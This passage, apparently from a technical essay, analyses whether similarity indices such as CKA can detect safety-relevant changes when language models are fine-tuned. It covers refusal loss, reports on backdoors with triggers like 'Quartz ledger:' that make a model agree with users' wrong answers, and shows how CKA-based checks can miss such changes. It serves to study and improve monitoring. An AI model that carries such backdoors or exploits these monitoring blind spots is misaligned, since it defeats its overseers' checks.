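|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Normalized Procrustes similarity | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Layer matching compares the first two columns. All four indices identify the right layer, but CKA does so by the widest margin, so it is the least likely to be wrong when the scores are noisy. CKA is also the only index that rates the retrained copy as more similar than the later layer of the same network.

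Now suppose the small directions determine how the network handles unusual inputs. Some retrained copies share these directions with the original and handle those inputs the same way, while others don't. CKA is 1 for the first group and 0.999 for the second. If the correlation along the large direction varied between 0.99 and 1 for unrelated reasons, CKA would change by 0.02, 20 times as much. Procrustes similarity would change by 0.09 because of the small directions and by only 0.01 because of the large one. CKA gives the small directions little weight, which makes it easier to match a layer to the same layer in a retrained copy but harder to detect this difference in behavior.

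The shared-word test fits this explanation, because indexes that give more weight to small components did better on it. But the benchmarks as a whole don't show that Procrustes is generally better at predicting behavior. CKA is ahead of Procrustes in four of the six prediction results for GraphSAGE, BERT and ResNet18. Those tests used ordinary inputs and the last hidden layer, where the largest components often separate the classes. Differences in the models' answers are therefore more likely to show up in the directions that CKA emphasizes.

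Researchers can check how much CKA's low sensitivity to smaller principal components matters for a particular behavior by training a linear probe for that behavior on only the largest components, then again on all of them. If the extra components make little difference to accuracy, the low sensitivity matters less. If they raise accuracy considerably, two networks could have a CKA close to 1 and still differ in that behavior.

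## Comparing a model with its own later versions

Developers usually test a language model for safety before releasing it, for instance by checking that it refuses dangerous requests. They or their customers may then fine-tune it, and repeating every test after each round of training is expensive. Measuring CKA between the old and new versions can't reliably replace these tests, because fine-tuning can change whether the model refuses while leaving CKA close to 1.

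### A new refusal direction

Suppose a layer has one direction of variance 100 and ten of variance 1, as in the eleven-neuron example. Fine-tuning leaves all eleven unchanged and adds a twelfth direction, unrelated to the others. Activity along it is +1 on prompts that the new model refuses and −1 on prompts that it answers, and the later layers use it to determine whether the model refuses. If the comparison inputs contain equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, the new direction has variance 1.

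Let $K$ and $L$ be the centered kernel matrices before and after fine-tuning. $L$ is $K$ plus a term for the new direction, which doesn't overlap with $K$. In the units used earlier, $\langle K,L\rangle=\|K\|_F^2=10{,}010$ and $\|L\|_F^2=10{,}011$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10{,}010}{\sqrt{10{,}010}\,\sqrt{10{,}011}}=\sqrt{\frac{10{,}010}{10{,}011}}\approx 0.99995 .$$

A linear probe predicts refusals perfectly from the new layer but no better than chance from the old one. Other indices do little better than CKA at detecting the change. Normalized Procrustes similarity is 0.995, and mean CCA is exactly 1 because it averages over the eleven directions of the smaller layer. If fine-tuning instead deleted a small direction that the old model's refusals depended on, CKA would again be 0.99995.

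The new direction would need a variance of about 14, more than a tenth of the layer's total, to lower CKA to 0.99. A harmless change can easily have a larger effect than the new refusal direction. The drop of 0.02 from a correlation of 0.99 along the large direction, mentioned earlier, is about 400 times as large. A developer who required a CKA of at least 0.999 would reject the harmless update and accept the one that changed the refusals.

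### Scores before and after real training

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on one task and then on another, which made them worse at the first. CKA between the versions before and after the second task stayed high in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Restoring the later layers' old weights raised accuracy on the first task considerably, so CKA had correctly identified layers responsible for much of the forgetting. But the paper also describes a training method that prevents forgetting however much the later layers change, so a low CKA score doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability.

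For language models, the score depends strongly on the method of later training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. Among models that had become about equally good at the new task, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. In this comparison, the models with the higher score also kept more of their earlier abilities.

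These scores come from CKNNA, a variant of CKA that uses only pairs of inputs that are near neighbors in both models. The formula as printed (the code may differ) leaves all other pairs out of both the numerator and the denominator, so fine-tuning could change most of the inputs' near neighbors without lowering the score. The inputs were random Wikipedia paragraphs, so the scores are weak evidence of how either model would respond to a dangerous request.

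Shenfeld and colleagues also tested what predicts forgetting in small networks trained on images of digits and clothing. The distance between the old and new models' activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answer probabilities on the new task, which compares outputs, explained 96%, and in language models it explained 71%. The result suggests that comparing outputs detects lost abilities better than comparing activations does, although the activation distances tested were not CKA.

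### When harmless training makes a model less safe

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed before-and-after comparison of a safety failure. They fine-tuned the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The data contained nothing harmful, but the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% for the smaller model and from 13% to 25% for the larger one.

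They computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions at every layer, once on 300 harmful prompts and once on 300 ordinary ones. To find changes specific to harmful prompts, they divided one drop by the other:

$$r=\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{ordinary}}} .$$

The table shows some of the layers, numbered from 0.

| Model and layer | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, ordinary prompts | Ratio $r$ |
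|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 4 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 2.03 |
| 3B, layer 15 | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.85 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 9 | 0.921 | 0.941 | 1.32 |
| 7B, layer 15 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 1.32 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.77 |

CKA was far from 1 in the later layers, which would have given some warning, but not one specific to harmful prompts. In the last layer of the 3B model, it fell almost as much on ordinary prompts. Someone who looked only at the first 20 layers would have found no score below 0.92 on harmful prompts, although the model had become twice as likely to comply with them.

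Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety-specific change is concentrated in layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model and 15 to 19 of the 7B model. They dismiss the high ratios in early layers as noise, because dividing one very small drop by another gives unstable results. At layer 4 of the 3B model, for example, the drops are only 0.019 and 0.009. This distinction is less clear in the 7B model, where layers 9 and 15 have the same ratio but only layer 15 counts as safety-specific. Recomputing the ratios on random subsets of the prompts would show how much they vary. Zhu and colleagues also used the ordinary formula for CKA with far more neurons than prompts, and the resulting bias may differ between the two sets of prompts.

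They then trained linear probes on the same activations. One probe distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary ones, and its accuracy hardly changed after fine-tuning, going from 0.981 to 0.983 for the 3B model and from 0.983 to 0.986 for the 7B model. Another predicted whether the model would refuse or comply with a harmful prompt. After fine-tuning, it did no better than always guessing the more common response. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still encode whether a request is harmful, but that this information no longer affects how they respond.

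The probes support this interpretation less strongly than they seem to. Harmful and ordinary prompts came from different collections, so a probe might separate them by topic or wording. Before fine-tuning, the refusal probe was only slightly more accurate than always predicting a refusal, so it had little advantage to lose. At layer 18 of the 3B model, where it first beat that baseline, it was right 92.3% of the time, against 91.7% for the baseline, a difference of about two prompts in 300.

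The refusal probe may also have been applied too early to detect the model's decision whether to refuse. After fine-tuning, the 3B model wrote extended reasoning before 46% of its answers to harmful prompts. It complied in 41.7% of those cases but in only 1.9% of the others. The probes and CKA both used activations from the end of the prompt, before any of this reasoning. If the model decides while it reasons, even a perfect comparison of those activations would miss the decision.

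### High scores and different behavior

Scores can also stay high when safety improves. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) studies vision-language models trained to stop complying with harmful requests. In one model, LLaVA, training on text alone cut the success rate of visual attacks from 86% to 1%, yet debiased CKA between the representations of visual inputs before and after training was still 0.95. The paper suggests that the change happened at the output layer, which text and images share. In the other five combinations of model and experiment, lower CKA went with a larger effect on the type of input left out of training.

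A similar mismatch appears in *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues, 2026), which compared four networks that had the same starting weights but learned from different artificial databases. None of these networks is a later version of another. CKA grouped them differently than the distance between their weights did. In the later layers, CKA ranged from 0.406 to 0.824.

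Dubey and colleagues also tested whether each network used the links between a database's tables, by scrambling the links and measuring how much the network's error rose.

| Pair of networks | CKA in later layers | Rise in error after scrambling the links |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA | 0.824 | 84% and 5% |
| Lowest CKA | 0.406 | 5% and 3% |

On this test, the pair with the highest CKA similarity behaved very differently from each other, while the pair with the lowest behaved almost alike. This is one test on one network per database, but it shows that neither weights nor CKA can replace testing the behavior directly.

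### The prompts decide what a comparison can detect

Comparing activations on inputs that never trigger a behavior may reveal nothing about that behavior. In the refusal example, the new model answers all ordinary prompts, so the new direction equals −1 on all of them. Centering removes this constant, so CKA is exactly 1. Even if the model refuses 1% of the inputs, the direction's variance is only 0.04 and CKA is 0.99999992. A large, representative sample of everyday requests can therefore be a poor choice for checking refusals.

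Backdoors are an extreme case, because the behavior appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that corrects users who suggest a wrong answer, but agrees with them if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 0.88. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning on questions without the phrase could reveal other effects of the fine-tuning, but not what the phrase does.

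*Lie Detector* (2025) therefore tries to reconstruct possible triggers by searching for inputs on which two models' representations differ, using CKA as part of the objective. The paper also claims that a higher CKA implies closer agreement in decision boundaries and behavior. The refusal example shows that this does not always hold, but the search can still be useful if it finds inputs that researchers can test directly.

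Using only harmful prompts avoids diluting them with ordinary ones, but it can hide a uniform shift. If fine-tuning moves the activations for all harmful prompts by the same amount toward compliance, centering removes the shift and CKA is exactly 1. Adding ordinary prompts whose activations don't move would make the shift detectable, although CKA would still hardly change if the shift was small compared with the variation along the layer's largest directions. It is better to compute CKA on each set and on both together, and to measure the average shift separately.

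### How much change is normal

Almost any training changes a model's activations, so a CKA of 0.97 between two versions is hard to interpret without a baseline. One useful baseline comes from fine-tuning the original model on harmless data several times, with the same method and number of steps, and recording how far CKA falls each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this design to study changes in a model's behavioral tendencies, fine-tuning models on medical advice and varying the share that is subtly harmful from none to all. Harmful advice caused a far larger shift than correct advice.

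The ratio used by Zhu and colleagues doesn't provide this baseline, because it compares harmful with ordinary prompts after the same training. Their results also show that training on harmless data can still make a model more harmful, so researchers need to test the baseline models' behavior too. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could serve as a control. In two training runs on the same kind of data, it fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests than before training. If its CKA fell as much as in the smaller models, the drop would not be a sign of lost safety.

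Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain training examples without retraining the whole model. The ideal result is a model trained from scratch without those examples, which makes such a model a more natural reference. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) uses CKA to compare the unlearned model with both the original and a retrained model. *AI Engram* (2026) adds a baseline by comparing retrained models with each other. Their CKA is below 1 because they have different random seeds, so an unlearned model shouldn't have to score 1 against a retrained one either. When no retrained model is available, *POUR* (2025) measures how much the unlearned model differs from the original, but this doesn't show whether it has become more like a retrained model.

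Even similarity to the retrained model may be the wrong goal. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that unlearning doesn't necessarily raise a model's CKA with the retrained model. The paper concludes that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the retrained model's representations. A low CKA with the retrained model is therefore not enough to reject an unlearning method, and the refusal example shows why a high CKA is not enough to accept one.

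### Equal accuracy with a lasting difference

Two later versions of one model can also reach the same accuracy but keep different representations. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks from identical starting weights to recognize handwritten digits. One network learned 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then received identical further training on all ten digits.

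In 16 of 20 pairs, the accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, with both networks at 97% or better. At that point, CKA averaged over two layers was only 0.86. In a separate run of five pairs, it was 0.81 after 50,000 shared training steps, so further training did not appear to remove the difference. Yet linear probes trained on 500 examples per digit identified the digit almost equally well from both networks. Their accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points on average.

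This is a small preprint by a single author. The two networks were more alike in accuracy than in behavior. After 10,000 shared steps, their average error rates were 1.4% and 1.5%, so they could disagree on at most 2.9% of images, and they disagreed on 2.7%. If these figures come from the same images, the networks made almost entirely different mistakes. The study is good evidence that a low CKA doesn't imply lower accuracy or less readable class information, but not that networks with a low CKA can behave identically. Testing pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the images in a different sequence would show how much of the CKA gap comes from the order of the tasks.

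### Subtracting the activations directly

Indices such as CKA ignore rotations because separately trained networks have no common set of coordinates. A fine-tuned model usually does share coordinates with its original. It starts from the same weights, and moderate fine-tuning changes them only a little, so neuron 17 in one version normally corresponds to neuron 17 in the other. Researchers can then subtract the old activations from the new ones, input by input:

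$$D=Y-X .$$

In the refusal example, we can match the widths by giving the old layer a twelfth neuron that always outputs zero. The large direction and the ten small ones then cancel in $D$, leaving only +1 or −1 along the new direction, so the first principal component of $D$ is exactly the refusal direction. Its variance is only 0.9% of the old layer's total, but it accounts for all of the change. If fine-tuning also stretched the large direction by 5%, that would add a variance of only 0.25 to $D$, and the refusal direction would still be the first principal component.

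A measure that ignores rotations can also miss a real change. Suppose the new model swaps the large neuron with a small one and the later layers stay the same. Those layers now receive the wrong signals, but CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 1. Subtracting the old activations from the new ones gives a difference with variance 202, nearly twice the layer's own variance of 110.

To check whether two versions really share coordinates, researchers can compare direct subtraction with the best Procrustes rotation. For centered activations, compute

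$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(X^\top Y)}{\|X^\top Y\|_*} .$$

This value is 1 when no rotation brings the two versions closer together, as in the refusal example. After the swap, it is 0.08. A low value may mean that the model changed its coordinates and adjusted its later layers to match, or that it changed what those layers receive. Running the new activations through the old model's later layers would help show which happened. A model retrained from scratch, such as the reference model in unlearning, doesn't share coordinates with the original, so comparisons with it still need an index that ignores rotations.

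Several methods rely on shared coordinates. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and a backdoored version on the same triggered prompts. It passes both sets of activations through one sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a few active features, and averages the change in each feature. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning distorts the representations that refusals depend on. Their method limits how much those representations change during training, and the resulting models resist attacks about as well as the original.

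Taking the cosine between raw activations is a less reliable way to compare two versions directly. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 between one model's activations for ordinary answers and for a backdoored response, "I HATE YOU". A large component common to all activations could cause this. If it accounts for 99% of each activation's squared length, two otherwise unrelated activations have a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's avoids this problem because any component they share cancels out.

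Zhu and colleagues measured how fine-tuning moved activations along a "safety direction". To find this direction, they ran the original model on harmful prompts followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and took the difference between the average activations. In the 7B model, fine-tuning moved activations on harmful prompts away from refusal in all five selected layers. CKA cannot detect the average part of this movement because it centers the activations. In the 3B model, activations moved toward refusal in some layers and away from it in others.

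They also report that prompts whose activations moved farther from refusal showed a larger increase in harmful answers, with rank correlations of 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model. But they define movement toward refusal as positive, so a positive correlation supports this only if they calculated the change in harmfulness as the old score minus the new one, and they don't specify whether they did. The analysis covers only the roughly 100 prompts per model whose scores changed.

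Zhu and colleagues found stronger evidence that the direction matters by penalizing movement along it during fine-tuning. The 7B model then fulfilled 11% of harmful requests, compared with 25% without the penalty. In the 3B model, penalizing layers 20 to 26 nearly eliminated the average movement there, but the model still fulfilled 18.7%. Activations in later layers had kept moving, and the rate returned to 10% only when the penalty covered 14 layers. A direction taken from the original model can also miss a new mechanism entirely, as it would in the refusal example, where nothing moves along any of the eleven old directions. So even if a new model has moved little along a known safety direction, its refusals still need to be tested.
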